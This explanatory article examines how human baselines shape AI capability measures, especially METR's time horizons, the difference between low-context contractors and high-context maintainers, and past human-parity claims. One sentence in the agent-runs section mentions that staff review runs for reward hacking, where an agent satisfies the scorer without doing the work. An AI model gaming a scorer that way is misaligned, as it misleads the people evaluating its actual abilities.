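# Low-context and high-context human baselines for measuring AI on technical tasks

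## What a human baseline is, and why skill and context are different things

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks that an AI system attempts, used as a point of comparison for the system's results. To get one, researchers recruit people (baseliners), set them the tasks and record how well or how fast they do. The practice is common where AI does technical work, such as programming, machine-learning research or laboratory science, because a test score alone means little there. For example, a model's score of 60% on a biology test could be worryingly high or unimpressive, depending on how biologists or students do on the same questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability in AI models, uses a similar example to argue for comparisons. It usually favours comparison with people over comparison with other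 AI models, because human ability changes slowly, whereas a developer who compares each model only with a stronger recent one can lose sight of how capable both have become.

A result such as "experts scored 62%" depends on how the baseline was designed. The score can change with who the participants were, how much they knew about the task beforehand, how long they had, which tools they could use, and whether they were paid more for good results. It also depends on which tasks they did and who or what graded the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to publish most of this, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time limit, the resources and the incentives. The concern is that bored, rushed or badly equipped participants will score artificially low, making a model that beats them look more dangerous than it is.

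A human baseline can also be too high for a fair test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to give people and machines matching test items and to decide which human abilities the comparison should include. A test that strains memory will understate what people can do, while a test that lets them draw on past experience may make the machine look far weaker. The choice between low-context and high-context baselines depends on whether that experience is a distortion to remove or part of what the test should measure.

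### Two things that make a person fast

Skill is general ability in a field, which a person carries from one job to the next. Context is the knowledge that makes someone good at working on a particular project. The most relevant definition here comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define context as information that experienced employees use to complete a task, but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack.

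Their example is a maintainer, a developer responsible for reviewing and accepting changes to a code repository, who is fixing a bug in a software package. The maintainer remembers earlier bugs in the package and can guess the cause of this one. They know the code well enough to find the faulty part quickly, and they know the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. Programming skill alone would not give them knowledge of those priorities.

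Context excludes whatever the task description contains, so whoever writes the task can turn context into instructions by writing it down. It also excludes what most outside experts know, so knowing Python or statistics never counts as context, however much it helps. Context therefore depends on both the person and the project, and the maintainer of one package is a newcomer to another.

| | Low context (new to the project) | High context (knows the project) |
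|---|---|---|
| **High skill** | A senior engineer in the first week at a new company | A long-time maintainer fixing a bug in their own package |
| **Modest skill** | A recent graduate with a bug report from a repository they have never opened | An average programmer who has looked after one firm's payroll software for ten years |

People in the left-hand column give a low-context baseline and people in the right-hand column give a high-context one, regardless of row. METR's contractors belong at the top left. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025), METR researcher Joel Becker similarly compares them to a skilled engineer in the first day or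 week on a job, as opposed to a maintainer who already knows the code.

Preparation does not always give people high context. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in machine-learning research, has an unusually strong baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks and paid each of them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. At least two people then attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. But during the reading they saw only a high-level summary of the problem, and any outside expert can read published literature. By METR's definition, the reading therefore added knowledge of the field but little or no context, whereas a contractor who spent the same hours working in an unfamiliar codebase would gain context.

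### What "expert" leaves open

The word "expert" can describe both the contractor and the maintainer, which causes confusion. METR's best-known result is the 50% time horizon, roughly how long humans take on tasks that an AI system is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length by "human expert completion time". It also says to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context, and that the estimates are probably longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in a day job. The research organisation Epoch AI republishes the figures in *METR Time Horizons*, which describes the measure as the time that "a human expert would typically take". A reader who takes "expert" to mean the maintainer will overestimate what the AI system can do.

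*STREAM (ChemBio)* partly addresses this problem. It notes that "expert" "allows much room for interpretation" and asks for each group's domain of expertise and its education or professional experience. These details describe skill, so a developer could meet the requirement without stating whether the baseliners had seen the project before. That omission hardly matters for self-contained biology questions, but in a software report it would leave out the most important fact about the baseliners.

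The average employee, doing their own job, is probably less skilled than METR's contractors but knows far more about the work, which puts them at the bottom right of the table. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their baseliners have much less context than average employees, which lengthens the measured times, and are likely much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that the instructions and files supply nearly everything a competent outsider needs. Missing context should therefore slow baseliners less on these tasks than on ordinary company work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) treats context and baseliner skill as separate issues, and adds that top engineers, such as the staff of AI laboratories, would be faster than its contractors.

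*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, proposes comparing AI systems with typical people rather than typical workers, using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, it would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms. This is a sensible yardstick for general abilities but would be a poor one for debugging a database. Most of the sample could not begin the task, so a system could outperform nearly everyone in it and still be of no use to a software company.

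### The same agent against two people

Suppose a company's invoicing package rounds some totals to the wrong cent. The company measures the time from opening the bug report to finishing a fix that a reviewer would accept. An AI agent takes 30 minutes. A contractor with eight years' experience, who has never seen the package, takes 75 minutes and spends most of them looking for where the rounding happens. The maintainer remembers a similar bug, opens the right file and finishes in 10 minutes.

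So the agent is two and a half times as fast as one skilled programmer and three times as slow as another, on the same bug. (The gap between the two people is not extravagant: on a handful of real issues, Kwa and colleagues found maintainers 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors.)

The contractor's 75 minutes support the claim that, given a clear bug report and unfamiliar code, the agent repaired this fault faster than a skilled programmer did. Neither knew the package, so this is fairly close to a comparison of ability. It is also the relevant comparison for a firm that has the package and nobody left who understands it. But it gives no reason to think the agent would speed up the people who maintain the package now.

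The maintainer's 10-minute time is evidence that the company would get this fix later if it gave the job to the agent. It isn't evidence that the agent is the worse programmer, because the maintainer's lead may come mostly from remembering last spring. That lead might disappear in a repository the maintainer had never seen.

Neither result shows that AI is better or worse than human programmers in general. The comparison also depends on what the company measures. If it checked only whether the totals were now correct, all three would tie. If the agent worked unattended and the maintainer needed two minutes to check its fix, the company might still benefit from using the agent, but it would then be measuring how long a person spends on the task rather than how long the task takes to finish.

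### History: early claims of human-level performance

This problem predates AI agents. The episodes below show how much a famous comparison can depend on a very small or poorly described group of people, though they have no bearing on how good current systems are.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 an annual competition used it to test image-recognition programs on 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category was not among a program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared programs with people. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, so the researchers relied on two "expert annotators" who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error rate of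 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. The other annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

GoogLeNet therefore made more errors than one expert annotator and half as many as the other. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from never considering the right category, which suggests unfamiliarity with the list of 1,000 names more than poor eyesight. Both annotators labelled the same 204 images, and if an image counts as correct when either of them got it right, the human error rate on those images is 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

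The 5.1% error rate came to be treated as the human level. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported a program with an error rate of 4.94%, which they believed was the first published case of a machine surpassing people on this challenge. The margin was 0.16 percentage points over one person. That person's score was based on 1,500 images, so random sampling of the images alone gives it a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than three times the margin. The researchers explained that the 5.1% came from a single well-trained annotator. They also cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, since programs still failed on everyday objects that any person would recognise. The paper's subtitle, which begins "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", does not include this caution.

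Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 5 of the 1,500 labels in the answer key to be wrong, a small share but larger than the gap behind the 2015 claim. Annotators are still relabelling ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports on seven people trained for the job, none of them a professional in the subject matter, who wrote a working definition for each category because the original names often misdescribe the pictures.

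There is a similar case in machine translation. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) compares two claims that sound alike but refer to quite different groups of people. In 2016, one group wrote that its system approached the accuracy of "average bilingual human translators" on some test sets. In 2018, another claimed parity with "professional human translators" in translating Chinese news into English.

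The second claim did not hold up under closer testing. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which professional translators compared machine translations with human ones. When they judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a difference that chance could explain. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the machine 37.0% of the time and the human 52.0%. The program and the human translators were the same in both cases, so the apparent parity here came from how little text the judges saw. The test material also favored the machine, because half of the Chinese texts were translations from English, which tend to be simpler than original writing. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports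 evidence against parity on only the texts first written in Chinese.

In other cases, nobody outside the project could check who the people were. Cowley and colleagues examined the claim in Stanford's annual AI Index Report that language models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. They could find only limited information about the human scores. Missing details included the number of participants, how they were recruited and the variation between them.

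## How human working time becomes a measure of AI capability

METR turns human working time into a score for an AI system in four steps. It times people on a set of tasks, combines the times for each task into one estimate of its length, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to task length.

### Timing the people

The first suite, from March 2025, contained 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the programmer writes a script to convert data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, each counted as eight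 hours long.

The contractors generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as they could. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it, which is the nth root of the product of n people's times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. Someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long cancel out, so one very slow person affects the result less. Failed attempts do not count, which probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are.

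Some tasks have no usable human time, for instance because too few people succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 of the original tasks themselves. METR later adopted a larger suite of 228 tasks, which the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They report that a typical task has about four human attempts and that 29% of tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

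### Running the agents

The March 2025 paper used about eight runs per agent on each task, and METR now launches six. An automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff then review suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the work.

For tasks with a continuous score, METR also uses human performance to set the pass mark. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. On these few tasks, human performance therefore determines both what counts as success and how long the task is.

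A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may well need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

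### Fitting the curve

The formula that connects the people's times to the agents' results is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task in one run.
- t is the length of the task, the geometric mean of the human times.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β is a positive number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

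Human working times supply t, and the agents' runs supply the passes and fails. For each agent, the fitting procedure finds the h and β that make its passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose an agent attempts four invented tasks, eight times each. The logarithms here are to base 2, so β is the change for each doubling of task length. (Another base would change β and leave h alone.)

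| Invented task | t | Passes in 8 runs | Observed rate | Fitted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing test | 15 minutes | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| Add an option to a command | 30 minutes | 6 | 75% | 73% |
| Convert a data format | 2 hours | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| Speed up a slow program | 4 hours | 1 | 13% | 12% |

The best fit has h = 60 minutes and β = 1.01. For the 30-minute task, log₂ 60 − log₂ 30 is 1, so the predicted chance of success is σ(1.01 × 1) = 0.73. For the four-hour task, the difference is −2, so the predicted chance is σ(1.01 × −2) = 0.12. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so it can be an hour even though none of the four tasks takes that long.

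The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes, 2.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Real agents' success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 on this scale. Unlike this fit, theirs gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

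A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. When METR first measured GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What happens when the human times change

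Apart from the few pass marks taken from human scores, the human baseline enters the calculation only through t. If the company timed faster people who took half as long on each of the four tasks (7.5 minutes, 15 minutes, one hour and two hours), the agent's passes and fails would stay the same, but its best-fitting horizon would drop from 60 minutes to 30, with β unchanged. In general, multiplying every t by some number multiplies h by that number, because t and h appear in the formula only as the difference between their logarithms.

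An error in only some of the times can change the curve's slope as well as the horizon. Suppose the two short times are right, but the two long ones were guesses and those tasks would really take people four and eight hours. Refitting gives a horizon of 85 minutes and a flatter curve, with a β of 0.76.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how large such errors could be by reanalyzing METR's data with the human times treated as uncertain estimates. If the times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The slope would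 change if the error grew or shrank with task length.

Human time may also be a poor stand-in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from data instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was nearly linear over most of the range, but tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that equal steps on METR's chart need not be equal steps in ability.

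### The original results

In March 2025 this method produced the chart that made the time horizon widely known. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of 2 seconds. In the current version of the paper, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of about 110 minutes. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

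Kwa and colleagues were more confident in that slope than in the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon together. Extending the line, they projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

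### Time Horizon 1.1 and the ceiling at 16 hours

In January 2026 METR moved to the 228-task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, revising the human time for 26 of the changed tasks. Some models' time horizons changed considerably.

| AI system | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
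| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR's 94-minute figure for o3 is more recent than the paper's 110-minute figure. The figures for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Both are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a weak indicator of difficulty, which may partly explain the drops.

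Estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend got steeper. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. For models since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties.

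The suite now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated how long the other 26 would take. The top of the scale, where the strongest agents now score, therefore depends mostly on estimates.

Newer models soon reached that end of the scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The newsletter Faster, Please! puts the model at roughly 16 hours in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, they would have reached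 only six or seven hours by May.

The 16-hour limit arises because the fit can locate the 50% point only if there are tasks on which the agent often fails. If the invented agent had passed all 32 of its runs, the data would set no upper limit on h, and a horizon of a week would fit as well as a horizon of a year. As failures become rarer, the estimate depends more on the analyst's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the example of a mistake in regularisation, the penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The figures in the table predate the correction, so those for the newest models are probably somewhat high.

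### The November 2026 update

METR responded by adding longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks should take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. It also reports that growth on automatically checkable work remains exponential, though models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, close to the 131 days that METR found with the January suite for models since 2023.

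The human completion times for these longer tasks are estimates because measuring them would take so many hours of work. Four people attempting a 100-hour task would need 400 hours in total, and six such tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts behind the March 2025 paper.

But estimated lengths matter more here than they did before. If METR overestimated every long task by a factor of two, the strongest agents' horizons would be nearly twice as long as they should be. Older models' horizons would hardly change, because their 50% point lies among short tasks that people actually attempted. The trend would therefore look faster than it is. METR's Tom Cunningham had already raised this worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025, according to METR's note on the method's limits. Underestimating the long tasks would hide some of the acceleration instead.

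Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated the time horizon of the strongest models available in November at 30 to 40 hours without any new human timing. He converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths. The result is a reasonable guess at how far the trend has gone, not a measurement, because the conversion relies on a relationship between index scores and horizons that held among earlier, weaker models.

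### What METR says the number means

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. One is that its task lengths reflect the working time of a newcomer, not a professional who knows the job.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons elsewhere can be very different. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, where agents had trouble seeing what was displayed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

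METR's last reason is that most jobs involve other people, and success in them is often a matter of opinion. They do not consist of well-specified tasks that a program can mark.

Records from inside AI companies give some idea of the combined effect of these reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate was 35%, up from 13%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore at or below two to four hours for this work, several months after METR had measured it at 16 hours for another company's model. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve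 models to users.

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to argue that METR-style charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. These are about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, where the figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Horizons converted from capability scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because each compares a converted horizon with an estimated one, but OpenAI's own success rates make it hard to dispute that horizons are shorter in practice.

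Naam acknowledges that METR's times come from generally skilled programmers and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would explain a large part of a 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about three for messier work and other factors.

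## How much faster maintainers were than contractors on the same issues

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers, so what a horizon means for a software team depends on how much faster the team's own people would be. METR measured that gap in one small experiment, reported in an appendix to the March 2025 paper, and found that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on the same issues. Critics often cite this result as a reason to distrust the headline horizons.

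### Six jobs from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (bug reports or requests filed by developers) from one of METR's repositories. One became two tasks, so the results list six. METR staff had solved the issues as part of their normal work, and the solutions were not in the AI models' training data. At least one issue concerned the code that draws each model's success curve, which is part of the analysis behind the time horizons.

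Outside contractors attempted the same issues, and so did three models from 2024: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many coding benchmarks keep only the issues that a program can check. METR applied no such filter here. Instead, maintainers read each solution as if it were a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the code, and gave it one of four scores:

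- 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging
- 0.75 if it had small blemishes but could go in
- 1 if it could go in as it stood

The scale has no 0.5, so every score shows whether the maintainer would have accepted the work or sent it back.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Contractor's time ÷ maintainer's |
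|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | not timed | – | – |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slight variant) | 1 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | not timed | – | – |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

Over the four issues with both times, the contractors took 356 minutes and the maintainers 35, a ratio of about ten.

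The lower end of the 5-to-18 range is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from issue 8, where a maintainer would have sent the contractor's work back. Finishing the work would have taken the contractor longer, so the true ratio for that issue is above 5.7. METR ignores failed attempts when it sets task lengths. Applying the same rule here would leave three ratios between 14 and 19, all from issues that took a maintainer five minutes.

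Those five-minute figures are also rough. Every maintainer time in the table is a multiple of five, which suggests rounding. The ratio for issue 1 would be 27 if the maintainer took three minutes and 12 if they took seven. The recorded times probably also exclude any thinking the maintainers did while filing the issues.

The comparison also covers very little work. The maintainers spent 290 minutes on the six jobs, but only 35 of those minutes were on the four jobs that also have a contractor's time. Nobody timed a contractor on the only long job, so the experiment can't show whether the gap persists on long tasks.

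### Who can judge a solution

METR also tried having contractors score the solutions. Different maintainers' scores had correlations of 88 to 91%, whereas contractors' had correlations of only 50 to 60%. Kwa and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the scoring scale may be part of the reason. To choose between 0.25 and 0.75, a reviewer has to know which flaws the project tolerates. Maintainers already know this, but contractors have to guess from the code and can easily guess differently from one another.

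Even when a few colleagues agree closely, their verdicts are not a fixed standard. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source repositories reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%.

Contractors took an average of 8 minutes to score a solution and maintainers 3.5. That is a much smaller gap than the one for solving the issues, but 3.5 minutes is a lot of time next to a five-minute job. Suppose a maintainer hands an issue to an agent, reviews the result once, and does the job personally if the result is unusable. With a review time of r, a personal working time of m and a probability p that the agent succeeds, the maintainer spends r + (1 − p)m on average. This is less than m only when p is greater than r/m. For a five-minute issue and a 3.5-minute review, the agent must succeed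 more than 70% of the time. For a 20-minute issue, 18% is enough. (Easy issues were quicker to review than the average, so the real threshold for five-minute jobs is probably somewhat lower.)

### Which time predicted the models' success

Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers. It required simple comments in ten Python files and took them less than five minutes. The models failed all 30 attempts at it.

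The formula behind the time horizon shows how badly the maintainers' time predicts that result. The next table gives the three models' predicted chances of success on issue 11, taking its length as either the maintainer's five minutes or the contractor's 93. It uses the models' horizons from the paper and a slope β of 0.6, the middle of the range for real agents.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Predicted success at 5 minutes | Predicted success at 93 minutes |
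|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 63% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 82% | 27% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 86% | 32% |

If each model made a third of the attempts, we would expect about 23 successes in 30 runs based on the maintainer's time and about 7 based on the contractor's. There were none, which is much closer to the estimate from the contractor's time.

Kwa and colleagues report that the models' success rates were reasonably consistent with the contractors' times, but that the maintainers' times predicted those success rates poorly. They conclude that time horizons may correspond better to low-context human labor than to high-context human labor.

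The 30 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again, so 30 runs on one issue amount to little more than one observation. Another issue points the other way. The models could consistently add a missing step that creates a folder in a data pipeline. This appears to be issue 1, where saving a chart produced an error about a missing file or directory. It took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The maintainer's time predicts this result better, because the models should have failed more often than not based on the contractor's time.

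The two five-minute issues whose results Kwa and colleagues describe in most detail had opposite outcomes, although the contractors took about equally long on both. Kwa and colleagues therefore say only that the models' performance is "not inconsistent" with the contractors' times.

### Contractors and models got stuck on different things

The contractors often did not know the tools and techniques that the code relied on. Kwa and colleagues quote questions such as "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a program that tracks data files and the steps that process them, and bootstrapping is a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The models could draw on this knowledge but had difficulty with the larger context of a real codebase.

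The contractors asked about bootstrapping and DVC, neither of which is context in METR's sense. Bootstrapping is in the textbooks, and an engineer who had worked on data pipelines might well know DVC. So some of the contractors' lost time reflects gaps in their general knowledge, and the 5-to-18 ratio overstates the effect of project familiarity alone. The contractors were highly skilled, and Newman's *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* (2025) argues that lack of skill is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but apparently not all of them had the skills this repository required.

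It also makes the match between contractors' times and models' results look less reliable. If METR had hired contractors who already used DVC, their times would have fallen while the models' success rates stayed the same. Contractors' times might then have predicted the models' results no better than maintainers' times did. Contractors and models may have struggled on the same issues partly by coincidence, and six jobs are too few to tell.

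### Should published horizons be cut by 5 to 18 times?

Newman thinks readers should discount the horizons substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the first version of METR's chart, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Newman reasons that someone who knew the codebase might do the same work 5 to 18 times faster, in 3 to 10 minutes. Newman then asks when AI will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take an experienced insider a month. Multiplying the insider's advantage of about ten times by a further factor of five for the higher success rate gives 50, which is 5.6 doublings, or 40 months at seven months each.

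A discount for context alone would cause a shorter delay. Dividing by 5 to 18 removes 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If the discount is correct and stays the same size as tasks get longer, it postpones a forecast by 16 to 29 months at the original pace, or by 10 to 18 months at the 131-day doubling time that METR has measured for models since 2023.

But the discount does not fit the test tasks it is applied to, which METR wrote to be self-contained. METR did not write its internal issues that way, and Kwa and colleagues give this as the reason contractors took so much longer than employees on them. A self-contained task has no long-time maintainer whose time could replace the contractor's, so a ratio from real issues can't correct its length.

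Newman's calculation makes more sense as a conversion to a different kind of work. If an agent has a one-hour horizon on METR's tasks, and if contractors' times also predict its success in real repositories, it should solve about half of the real issues that take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. The second assumption is the same thinly supported finding from the experiment, and the conversion rate varied more than threefold among only four issues. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the multiplier would shrink on longer tasks, and Newman largely agreed.

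Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, treating the same table as strong evidence that METR's human times, and therefore the AI abilities it reports, are inflated. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes a contractor five hours and a better-qualified engineer one hour. Calling it a five-hour task for "humans" would mislead a company that wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 could replace its engineers.

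Witkin's complaint about how people describe the chart is fair, but "inflated" implies that the maintainer's time is more correct than the contractor's, and it isn't. The contractor's time is too long only as an estimate of what the maintainer would need. Witkin also attributes the gap to "relevant expertise", which covers both knowing statistics and knowing METR's code. Better recruiting could fix a lack of statistical knowledge, but anyone new to the repository would lack knowledge of METR's code.

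In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the pseudonymous blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues that Kwa and colleagues found in this experiment that their horizons match low-context people, but did not conclude that they are measuring the wrong thing. The blogger says most software work is high-context, so the relevant question is how AI compares with people who know their codebase. The blogger wants METR, resources permitting, to use tasks with as much context as an average software job and baseliners who are familiar with that context.

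This argument is sound for predicting which jobs AI could take over, but weaker for measuring progress over time. A measure of progress should track which tasks AI systems can do, and contractors' times did that better than maintainers' times in METR's limited data. A measure based on maintainers would also be harder to keep consistent for years, because each repository has its own few maintainers and their advantage varies by issue.

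Albanie, commenting online on the paper, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same gap. Albanie puts it at roughly tenfold and attributes most of it to onboarding, meaning the time maintainers had already spent learning the code, its tools and its history. AI agents don't usually see the chat threads, emails, plans and records of earlier work that a new employee absorbs over months, although they could read all of it much faster than a person. Albanie calls this a "context overhang" and predicts that once companies supply the material, agents will gain most of what people gain from onboarding, and horizons will jump.

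The commenting task fits this view poorly, because an agent working on issue 11 already had the ten files, and emails seem unlikely to have been what it lacked. Kwa and colleagues' remark that models struggled with the larger context of a codebase could mean that the models lacked information or that they could not use what they had well. Albanie's prediction follows only if the main problem was missing information. The rise in horizons since then does not settle the question, because METR measures them on tasks that need little context.

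METR makes a narrower claim than any of these, that the horizon is a valid measure of low-context labor. In its note on the method's limits, METR says that different conventions for the human times, such as counting failed attempts, could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It gives no number for the effect of low context. Readers could conclude that context has only a modest effect, but the only measurement METR has made of that effect is several times larger.

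### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, which timed maintainers and contractors on the same issues. The models it tested are now two years old, and time horizons have risen from o1's 39 minutes to many hours, so a current agent may well pass the commenting task. The ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times should go out of date more slowly, but the main evidence for it is still four pairs of times from one organization's repository.

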